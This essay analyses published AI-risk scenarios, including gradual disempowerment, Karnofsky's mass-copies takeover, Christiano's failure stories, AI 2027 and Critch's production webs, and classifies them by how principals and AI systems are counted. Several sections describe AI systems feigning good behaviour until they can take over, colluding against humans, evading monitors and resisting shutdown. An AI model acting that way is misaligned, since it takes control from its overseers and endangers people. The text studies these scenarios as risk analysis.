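Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that the convincing versions of the threat either rely on misaligned AI or leave power in the hands of a few people. Wages may disappear, but people will still own capital and can have AI invest it. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

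His argument relies on a small number of principals. He asks why the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they all lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. When he tries to make the threat stronger, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs. If one defector can restart the race, an agreement is harder to keep with more parties. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 86 per cent for three parties but only 36 per cent for twenty.

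Kulveit replied that these dozens of people don't control states and companies as much as Davidson assumes. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution as much as they direct it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects AI in government to be aligned with institutions, leaving officials to approve whatever the AI decides.

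If he is right, counting principals by legal responsibility would miss the change. The state would still be legally responsible for its AI systems and count as one principal, even though no person in it could redirect them. In practice, the case would have moved towards zero/multi, Critch's label for work that involves no particular human principal.

Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. Another reader objected to the royal comparison, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and the threat of revolution. One of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept the loss in exchange for a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others to do the same.

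Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose control, because anyone making that claim has to explain why even the most powerful people would fail to protect themselves. The objection is much less reassuring for everyone else, since Davidson accepts that markets and cultural change could disempower most people without anyone setting out to seize power.

He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, would be working on alignment. They would probably fix the remaining faults if they were aligned enough to help, and if they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI. Because the process is gradual, he expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond then. Part I of Christiano's story gives a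 reason to doubt this, since people in it see problems emerging but disagree about whether they are serious, and then depend on automated help to fix them.

### The price of staying in charge

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection that if developers could align each AI system with its principal at little extra cost, people could ask their AI whether a plan would leave them powerless and choose another if it would. One of the paper's authors answered that faithful representatives may still fail to solve collective problems. Several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still reach no settlement, because each fears that a complicated agreement will eventually leave it powerless.

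A defender of the paper described the problem as a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same while keeping its people in charge. The defender expected Team A to win and its people to lose control. Greenblatt replied that Team B's AI could compete in almost the same way as Team A's and still let Team B's people decide how to use the resources in the long run. Keeping people physically alive would cost little, since feeding everyone currently takes around 1 per cent of world output.

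Greenblatt and the defender disagree largely about whether B must give up resources once or continually to stay in charge. Suppose the teams start equal and A's resources grow by 10 per cent a year. If staying in charge takes a tenth of B's resources once, B always has 90 per cent as much as A. If it reduces B's growth to 9 per cent a year, B has 40 per cent as much as A after a century and about 1 per cent after five centuries. Greenblatt thinks a single sacrifice could be enough, because well-aligned AI would help to align its successors. The defender expects that checking each new system will continue to take a lot of resources, and that people who skip the checks will keep increasing their advantage.

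Both sides of that debate treat competition as the main force. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI well before it displaces them, and thinks the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect pressure from the economy, the state and culture to weaken it. Jedlička's examples show that people have shaped earlier technologies, but not that they can do so after losing their economic value, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues consider new. His objection is therefore more persuasive about the early years, when workers can still strike and states still need their taxes.

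## Sudden takeover by copied systems, recounted

In the gradual stories, people have years to strike, vote or change the rules. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a defeat that could come much faster. Karnofsky argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower people by outnumbering them, because a developer that has trained one such system can immediately run an enormous number of copies.

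### From one training run to 300 million copies

Like Hubinger, Karnofsky assumed that training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. He therefore asked how many copies a developer could run with the amount of computing it had just used for training. He adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing such AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. His assumptions were:

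- the first human-level system arrives around 2036 and can do any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer;
- training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP;
- running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

Dividing the second figure by the third gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, which is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently.

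These assumptions date from 2022, and the result changes in proportion to them. The compute assumed for running each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, so using that estimate and changing nothing else would give about 32 million copies. Karnofsky thought using central estimates throughout would give more copies, but at a later date.

The result is also a number of copy-years, not a number of copies. If training took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months, the computers must have been four times as powerful and could run almost 1.3 billion.

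In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This is a sixth of Karnofsky's figure, but Amodei's geniuses think ten times as fast as we do, so they are equivalent to 500 million people thinking at human speed. Amodei offers the 50 million as an illustration and does not derive it.

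Calling the copies a country suggests that they have one will. Amodei imagines a national security adviser who wonders whether the country is hostile, which treats all 50 million copies as a single actor. The adviser also worries that terrorists might use some of the inhabitants as mercenaries, which requires counting the inhabitants separately and allowing for many principals. A third worry is that a dictator or a company controls the whole country, in which case there is one principal. But Amodei also warns that the geniuses could have a wide range of motivations and notes that models behave differently in different circumstances, so one hostile copy would not prove that the whole country was hostile.

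### One lab, then many customers

Karnofsky expects the developer to run the copies itself at first. Later, AI spreads through the economy, where it helps run companies and perhaps operates vehicles, robots and military equipment. The AI systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to overpower humanity together, like the mutinous ship's crew in the debate over Hubinger's argument.

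The table places Karnofsky's story in one of the four cells, which he did not do himself. This placement assumes that the developer counts as one principal and has one model family, which it later rents to many firms. The last column also assumes that the AI systems are working together against people.

| Stage | By instance | By family | By aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab runs all the copies | single/multi | single/single | single/single |
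| Many firms rent the copies | multi/multi | multi/single | multi/single |

The family and aims columns match for different reasons. Copies belong to one family because of how the developer made them, while they share an aim because Karnofsky assumes that, "for some weird reason", people consistently design AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason for later posts. He mentions that AI systems could email one another, which explains how they might communicate but not why they would agree.

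Karnofsky's argument depends on whether the systems coordinate, however we count them, as we can see by varying the coordination and the count separately. Someone who counts by family may feel that the premise of coordination needs no defence, since a single system does not have to coordinate with anyone, and Hubinger's expectation that similar systems will coordinate easily encourages this thought.

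| What the firms rent | Do the AI systems coordinate against people? | AI systems by family | Does Karnofsky's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| One family | No | 1 | No |
| Three unrelated families | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Three unrelated families | No | 3 | No |

When a reader asked why AI systems would have goals in common, Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer. He thought the chance of shared goals was at least reasonably high if developers made all the systems by very similar processes. This argument from common origin supports the premise only to the extent that a common origin produces common goals.

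Karnofsky uses the same premise to answer a familiar objection, that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will stop any of them from bringing down civilisation. He accepts this objection to many horror stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails here because, if AI systems have different goals from people and will coordinate, all that matters is how the numbers and resources of AI compare with those of humans.

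Suppose three companies run 100 million copies each. If all 300 million revolt, people have no AI on their side. If only one company's copies revolt, the other companies' copies outnumber them two to one, even without counting humans. The total number of copies is the same in both cases. Karnofsky's comparison of AI with humans depends on there being two sides, and the balance-of-power objection depends on there being more, so both already count by aims.

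Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level AI systems. He thinks this could be dangerous too, because a single AI that escaped its developer's control would have so much computing power available to run copies of itself. This version starts with one AI system under every counting rule and may end with millions of instances.

### Many systems that fail together

Part II of *What failure looks like* comes closer to explaining why many systems would turn on people at once. Christiano's influence-seeking systems need not agree on anything beforehand. At first they gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but people may not agree on an expensive response without a clear warning. People who handle small failures well may never see a medium-sized one.

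People can try to detect and suppress influence-seeking, but Christiano thinks this works only while the watchers understand more than the systems they watch. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, people have to automate the suppression, and training may make the automated watchers influence-seeking too. A thousand more of these watchers would count as a thousand more instances, but they may not provide any reliable check.

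Eventually, society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system that behaved well because people could replace it now has more to gain from securing its position after such a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or some other crisis. A few systems fail and make the crisis worse, which pushes other systems into situations they were not trained for.

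A simple threshold model, of the kind sociologists use for riots, shows that the number of systems is a poor guide to how far such a cascade spreads. Suppose that of ten systems, the first fails in the crisis, the second fails once one other has failed, the third once two others have failed, and so on, until all ten have failed. If the second system were slightly sturdier and failed only after two others had, the cascade would stop after the first failure, even though there would still be ten systems and the other nine would be unchanged.

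Part II gets the same labels as Part I. It is multi/multi when counting instances, and multi/single when counting families if all the institutions rent systems from the same family. Both labels fit before and after the collapse, because Christiano describes people left facing a number of powerful systems and doesn't suggest that one of them commands the rest.

Counting by aims is harder, because the count depends on what happens in the crisis. Kokotajlo has suggested that "correlated automation failure", Christiano's name for the collapse, is a euphemism. He pictures powerful AI systems deciding that it is time to defect and forming a coalition that takes charge, as in a coup. On his reading, there are many separate aims before the crisis and one coalition after it. If the systems instead fail in a chain, no coalition forms and the count stays high. People could lose control either way, but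 if a coalition forms, they might be able to negotiate with it.

Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster. Military leaders give an order and nothing happens, because the automated institutions they nominally command no longer obey. Their attempt to respond may fail for the same reason.

### Many systems at the start, one at the end

Kokotajlo's 2019 soft takeoff story begins much like Christiano's. One AI system then gets more hardware, invests more in improving itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought this required sudden AI progress. They expected something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many rivals staying roughly level.

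He replied that a lead in time becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be. Technology projects often have leads of that length. Given this kind of progress, he thought there was a 30 per cent or greater chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

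A few months later, Kokotajlo found that his argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose public research produces 100 ideas a year and the leading project also has 100 secret ones, so its rivals need a year to catch up. If research becomes ten times faster, they need only about five weeks. The lead required for world domination falls from 30 years to three, but it is 3,000 ideas in both cases and the project still has only 100, so faster progress alone has not brought it closer to domination.

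Christiano argued that a project that keeps its discoveries to itself cannot trade them for what others know, and so will fall behind projects that do trade. He found it more plausible that a major world power could pull ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company could succeed if a large share of the important research, such as 30 per cent, took place inside it from the start.

The scenario starts as multi/multi under the instance, family and firm rules. Clarke and Martin's label of "unipolar" also depends on a counting rule. The winner would presumably run many copies of itself, so the number of AI systems would never fall to one if each instance were counted.

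Kokotajlo mostly counts projects, which is closer to counting principals. He considered whether weaker projects might unite against the leader, and answered that a successful coalition is "just another project". Any alliance that wins then counts as one winner, so his prediction is more likely to come true. He wondered whether the entire world economy might be a project with a decisive advantage today, but thought the description fitted an AI coalition better because only a few people would control it.

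### The copies in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent story of this kind, combines Karnofsky's copies with a race between countries. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain automates its own research with a series of models called Agents. Agent-4 has aims of its own, and researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of this. In one of the two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and it designs a successor loyal to itself. People lose control of the future, and AI kills almost all of them in 2030.

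In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario was meant to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, since a vaguer story is more likely to be true. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The table gives the number of copies of each model. The last column multiplies copies by speed, to allow comparison with Karnofsky's figure.

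| Time in the story | Model | Copies | Speed, compared with a person | Equivalent at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 6 million |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | Not stated | – |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | About 50 times | 15 million |
| After the committee's vote | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 60 times | 18 million |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | Not stated | – |

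These numbers are far smaller than Karnofsky's, but much of the difference arises because OpenBrain uses only 6 per cent of its computing power to run the 200,000 copies in March. If it used all of its computing power for this, and the amount needed rose in proportion to the number of copies, it could run about 3.3 million. That would be equivalent to 100 million at human speed, which is a third of Karnofsky's figure.

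The figure of "200,000 copies" partly measures computing power. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, each automated programmer uses the equivalent of about four copies, which may be a group of smaller, specialised models. OpenBrain therefore has 200,000 AI systems if we count copies, about 50,000 if we count programmers, and one if we count model families.

OpenBrain's staff change how they count copies during the story. In April, the safety team treats copies of Agent-3 as separate witnesses. It asks one copy the same question twice, wiping its memory in between, and looks for inconsistent answers. By September, people in the company say "Agent-4 thinks that" and mean the whole collective. In the story, this is because individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, since it happens all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as human organisations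 do. Medium-sized groups of copies do the same. A group can therefore have an aim that none of its members has, and anyone who counts by aims has to choose which of these nested groups to count.

The family rule also has a problem, because it groups Agent-4 with the system that monitors it. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and then receives much more training, so the two belong to one family. Yet OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. Agent-3 is not a very good monitor, but it doesn't collude with Agent-4, and its tests supply some of the evidence against Agent-4.

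Agent-5 is nearly the opposite case. Agent-4 creates it by rewriting much of its own network as something closer to an ordinary computer program, so it is unclear whether Agent-5 still belongs to the same family. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has a jumble of drives, mostly about doing research, while Agent-5 has the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Counting strictly by aims gives two systems, but they work together throughout.

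### When to count

By 2028, Agent-5 and the Chinese model DeepCent-2 both have aims that conflict with people's, and they agree to support each other against humanity. In 2029 they persuade their governments to end the rivalry between the two countries with a peace deal, under which a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 replaces both AIs. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' aims, though people believe it will serve both nations.

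The next table counts each country as one principal and considers only its leading model.

| Time in the story | What the countries run | By instance | By family | By aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Agent-2 in both, after China steals it | multi/multi | multi/single | multi/multi |
| Early 2028 | Agent-5 in America, DeepCent-2 in China | multi/multi | multi/multi | multi/multi |
| End of 2029 | Consensus-1 in both | multi/multi | multi/single | multi/single |

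The family entry for 2028 assumes that DeepCent-2 comes from a new pretraining run. This is likely but not certain, because the story says only that DeepCent would have to train its own models from August 2027 on.

Counting by family gives the first and last rows the same label, even though the governments' role changes. In February 2027, each country directs its own copies of Agent-2, which mostly does what people ask. By the end of 2029, the governments direct nothing. Strictly speaking, the last row no longer describes delegation, because Consensus-1 has two principals only in name. Under every rule except the instance rule, a single label for the whole story would be true at some dates and false at others. The instance rule gives the same label throughout, so it doesn't show the merger.

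*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, doubts that the merger would happen. It argues that an AI's values are bound up with its whole design, so extracting them and building them into a successor might take too long even if someone knew how. The two AIs might prefer to fight, or to hold a lottery to decide which of them is eliminated. A lottery or a merger would leave one AI in command, but the winner of a lottery would keep its own values, while a merged successor would have a mixture. People would have much more reason to care which of these happened if one of the AIs were friendly to them.

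The right date for the count depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to prevent the takeover should count while people can still stop it. *AI 2027* puts the end of that period at about December 2027, when OpenBrain and DeepCent are still rivals. Their rivalry is a large part of why nobody stops. In October, the committee hears that DeepCent is only two months behind, and in November the President refuses a pause because America is winning. Calling the story unipolar because Consensus-1 ends up with no rival would leave out the competition that made the outcome hard to avoid.

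The number can also go up and down within a few months. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with three strong American companies instead of one. In early 2027 there are four leading companies but only three model families, because DeepCent's Deep-1 is a fine-tuned version of OpenBrain's stolen Agent-2. In October, two of the American companies merge and adopt a single model, leaving three companies and two main families. In November, Agent-4 becomes available to any government with enough computing power, which raises the number of possible principals to dozens without adding a model family.

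In this version, Agent-4 and Deep-1 meet inside DeepCent and agree to something like a corporate merger, designed so that neither can betray the other. Both seem to descend from Agent-2, so the family rule would have counted them as one AI system before they met, even though they distrusted each other enough to need a contract.

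## Production webs of automated firms, recounted

Critch's production web story begins with managers who buy software because it helps them run their companies, and ends with human extinction. In the takeover stories, by contrast, people lose control to AI systems that have been waiting for a chance to seize it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the production web story in four versions, numbered 1a to 1d.

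### How the web forms

In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. The software analyses a company's cash flow, workflows, messages and office relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them and settle some conflicts. Variants spread to nearly every industry, replacing managers at many levels and sometimes chief executives.

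A more automated firm can deliver sooner, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively, so its rivals have to automate too or lose business. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together these firms can operate without input from companies outside the web. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of the firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

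Each firm roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its true objective is encoded in a large, opaque set of learned parameters, which developers tuned for good business results early in the boom. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. The firms' own directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because the test in competition law is whether consumers benefit, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

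Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' sites are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which are critical to people but not to machines.

The other versions change who does what, and when.

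| Version | What firms automate first | Why oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Firms abandon human-run banks, and regulators lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Software engineering | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms |
| 1d | Bargaining between companies | Organisations run by software expand faster than governments can coordinate |

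In 1b, the coding assistant comes first, and one firm later uses it to build a management assistant. In 1c, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. In every version, automation increases, people lose control, and eventually nobody survives.

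### The walk to the restaurant

Critch thinks the versions end the same way because they share a robust agent-agnostic process, which here is the competitive pressure to produce. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Changing the whole group's mind might be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than persuading that person to leave the group.

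A process this robust probably has a control loop, feedback that corrects deviations. In the production web, firms that are slow to automate lose business to faster ones, so the economy keeps automating whichever firm is ahead. An observer could therefore predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will go first. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent. He also notes that some of these processes, such as the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations running, protect people.

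Critch explains the extinction in two ways. His agent-based explanation is that many agents contributed and none was primarily responsible, so a natural remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against marginalising or killing people. His process-based explanation is that competition gradually excluded people from control and then from existence, which suggests easing the competition and giving firms more cooperative ways to interact. He considers these explanations compatible, like chemical and biological accounts of the human body, and thinks both remedies are arguably necessary. But he expects that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies will not be enough to stop the process.

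The strength of the control loop depends on how competitive the economy is. One reader pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers might turn against automated firms. Either would slow the process and give people longer to react.

### Why would a firm act against its owners?

In the comments under Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, objected that the management assistants fail to pursue their owners' goals. She read this as the familiar problem of one misaligned system, repeated in many firms. Christiano agreed and added that a firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as possible. He asked when such a firm would start using its resources against its shareholders, and why its automated chief executive would not explain to the board what was happening. He argued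 that if food and oxygen ran short, aligned systems should work as hard to secure them as they do to power their factories.

Christiano accepted that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but thought this leaves open who benefits from the proceeds. He also thought people could afford to spend some of the proceeds on themselves. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. In the simplest model, where wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, your share falls by only 31 per cent. Either way, people would be thousands of times richer.

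Critch's main reply was that owners would knowingly accept a little less alignment to keep up. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The directors then realise that these meetings slow the firm down, and they tell the chief executive to go ahead without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they insist, and it follows their instructions throughout. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to strike a deal, partly because competition law can make such deals illegal.

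A simple game shows why the boards might do this. The table gives one board's payoff, and the other board faces the same choice.

| This board's choice | Other board keeps its meetings | Other board drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the meetings | 3 | 0 |
| Drop the meetings | 4 | 1 |

Each board gains by dropping its meetings whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with 1 instead of 3. An AI system that faithfully served its board would not remove this incentive, but it might help the boards reach an agreement.

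Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. Similarly, if a firm keeps 99.99 per cent of its alignment with each decision and nobody corrects the drift, it has almost none left after a million decisions. If the board fully restores the firm's alignment every 100 decisions, alignment never falls below 99 per cent. If the board does so only every 10,000 decisions, alignment falls to 37 per cent before each correction. Small losses therefore become dangerous mainly when the board stops correcting them, as happens in Critch's account.

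Christiano answered that a system that keeps you happy with each decision while drifting away from what you want is a central example of misalignment. Critch was willing to call the firms misaligned, so part of the disagreement was about the word. Whether the label fits a particular AI chief executive depends on what it tells its board. If it explains that dropping the meetings could eventually kill everyone and the board insists on dropping them anyway, most of the fault lies with the board. If it knows that its plans will kill the directors and carries on because nobody is checking, it is not trying to do what they want.

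### Can production be a shared aim?

Critch gave another argument that does not depend on boards dropping their meetings. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within A cares only about power and efficient business, and it makes A more productive. B feels threatened and copies the subculture. The parts of each culture devoted to production then cooperate with each other better than the two cultures do as a whole, because "produce more" is a simpler aim to agree on than everything people value.

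Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. He argued that if American and Chinese widget makers shared their methods freely, each would lose out to rivals that charged for theirs. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would benefit. That is possible, but firms that serve their shareholders can make the same bargain, so it gives no advantage to firms that care only about production.

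This part of the dispute is about counting AI systems by their aims. Two firms that each want to maximise their own output have indexical preferences, like the two letting assistants that compete for one flat. Unless each firm also wants the other to produce more, counting by aims gives as many AI systems as there are firms. Critch's argument requires a stronger shared aim than his original story provides, because each firm in that story pursues production in its own industry.

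### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that governments would intervene. The United States and China already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn both countries' leaders of the danger, and a handful of powerful governments could slow down together. Shulman thought this might fail if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers. He also accepted that the United States and China could wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, though he thought they probably would not.

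Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would each keep reducing their control over AI until people died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3 per cent.

Kosoy and another commenter asked why well-aligned AI systems could not work out the necessary agreements themselves. They might well, but only if they become good enough at bargaining before the boards give up control. Rohin Shah proposed a compromise, which Critch accepted, that the story needs both poor alignment and poor coordination and becomes largely implausible if people fix either one. This supports Critch's view that coordination matters but weakens his view that work on individual systems cannot be enough.

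### Recounting the web

Critch called his stories multipolar and used them to argue for more research on multi/multi delegation. The table classifies the stories under different counting rules, which he did not do. The last column concerns his claim that fixing particular systems or companies would not be enough.

| What we assume | Counting rule for AI systems | Cell | Does Critch's claim hold? |
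|---|---|---|---|
| Separately owned firms | Firm | multi/multi | Yes, unless better alignment is enough on its own |
| Separately owned firms that rent one model family | Family | multi/single | Less clearly, since one supplier might slow every firm |
| The same investors own and direct all the firms | Firm | single/multi | Much less clearly, since the firms need not compete |
| The same investors own all the firms, which rent one family | Family | single/single | Much less clearly, for both reasons |
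| Organisations run by software, with nobody able to instruct them | Firm | zero/multi | Yes, and there may be no owner to persuade |

For the rows where the investors own all the firms, the firm rule counts each subsidiary's AI separately.

In Critch's scenario, the management tools come from competing companies that use variants of one published algorithm, so counting by family would normally give several systems. The multi/single label fits only if every firm rents from the same supplier, which Critch did not assume.

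Firms that rent the same model still compete, but their supplier could require every customer to keep its board meetings. No firm could then gain an advantage by dropping them, and the boards would not need to negotiate with each other. Critch doubts that intervening on one company will be able to change the whole process, but this intervention would. The requirement would fail if customers could run modified copies of the model, or if a rival supplier offered a model without it.

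### When the same investors own the firms

Common ownership weakens Critch's claim more directly because it removes some of the competition that drives the story. Another commenter on his post noted that a typical investor holds shares in competing firms. If company A gains a little by ruining company B, A's share price rises, but an investor in both may lose overall. An investor who lives next to a factory can also lose if the factory pollutes to raise its profits. A firm that maximises its own share price may therefore act against its owners' interests, even if its AI system does exactly what its managers ask.

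Suppose one group of investors owns both firms in the game above and instructs both boards. The two payoffs total 6 if both boards keep their meetings, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does, so the investors will want both boards to keep them. If the investors can act as one, the scenario changes from multi/multi to single/multi, and the race ends without a treaty.

Partial common ownership could be enough to stop the race. Suppose each board gives the other firm's payoff a weight *w*, which is 0 if it ignores the other firm and 1 if it values both firms equally. If the other board keeps its meetings, keeping yours is worth 3 + 3*w* and dropping them is worth 4. If the other board drops its meetings, keeping yours is worth 4*w* and dropping them is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, keeping them is better when *w* is greater than one third, which is well below the level at which anyone would call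 the two firms a single principal.

Common ownership can give the owners a chance to slow down, but only within limits. A firm outside the group, in the same country or another, can still automate faster and take the group's customers. The investors must also be able to direct the firms they own, and the overwhelmed directors in version 1a no longer understand theirs. Owners who act together may still ignore damage that falls on everyone else, so people who own nothing have to rely on the owners wanting to slow down.

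### Organisations without a principal

Version 1d removes the owners as well. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a currency and promotes it by giving away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, which follow rules written in code and make payments automatically. The DAOs look for profitable deals between companies, arrange them by email and take a share of the profits. There are five DAOs after 30 days and dozens after 60.

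By day 150 the DAOs have deals with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to trade. One DAO makes money on the stock market, buys controlling shares in many property companies and builds free houses, eventually 100,000 a day. Most people are delighted. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet and the space above it between them to avoid conflict. The ending is the same as in the other versions.

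At first, these DAOs plausibly act on behalf of the developers who launch them, which would make the developers the principals and the story multi/multi. But if a developer has no right to a DAO's profits and cannot instruct or stop it, it is hard to say that the DAO acts for the developer. CoinMart benefits when people use its currency, but this alone does not make it a principal, just as a shopping centre's landlord benefits from its tenants' sales without being their principal. If nobody else qualifies, the number of principals is zero, a case that none of the four cells covers. Critch's labels zero/single and zero/multi, which he introduced for areas of research, could be extended to cover it.

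The property deal is also hard to classify. When a DAO buys a company that still employs people, those people work for the DAO. The classification describes people who delegate to AI, so it has no category for an AI system that delegates to people.

The recount that most favours Critch is the one in which the firms are DAOs with no shareholders. Christiano's question about why a firm would harm its shareholders then does not arise, and intent alignment, which means trying to do what your principal wants, has no clear meaning for such a system. He could still reply that someone made a mistake by releasing an organisation that answers to nobody, and that aligned AI would help other people defend themselves against it. Both points are reasonable, but once the DAOs are running, there are no owners who could fix the problem if they had better advice.

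### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina's bill on automated companies would allow something close to these organisations. It is part of a wider rewrite of the country's company law, which the government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. Six days later, President Javier Milei promised "non-human corporations", operated entirely by AI agents or robots, in a *Financial Times* article, the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). Existing law does not provide for a company without persons, whether humans or legal entities that humans represent, according to the business newspaper El Cronista.

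The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) classifies a company as "Automated" if it uses AI agents or other autonomous systems for its ordinary business without needing human workers. The company must include that word in its name. The draft also recognises the DAO as a separate type of company, which can take decisions and distribute profits according to its technical rules.

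The bill would make human shareholders optional, but it would still require people in other roles. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, even a DAO needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The draft's general definition of a company requires at least one person, but this can be another company, so someone looking for the human owner might have to follow a chain of companies.

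If we count by legal responsibility, the principal is the company itself, which must pay from its own assets for the damage its AI systems cause. But if AI runs the company and it has no human shareholders, the AI is then acting on behalf of a company that contains little except the AI. The human representative is a poor substitute for a principal, since someone can sign for an organisation without owning it or deciding what it does. A DAO could thus have a human signatory and a party to sue, but no human for whom it works.

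The draft also has its own test for common ownership, which links two companies if one holds more than 10 per cent of the other or if the same persons control both. Control means having enough votes to take ordinary decisions or appoint most of the directors, or otherwise having a dominant influence. Twenty funds that each owned 5 per cent of every automated company would together own the whole web, but if they acted separately, their shareholdings alone would not link the companies. In terms of the game above, the companies might have good reason to consider one another's profits while the law treated them as unrelated.

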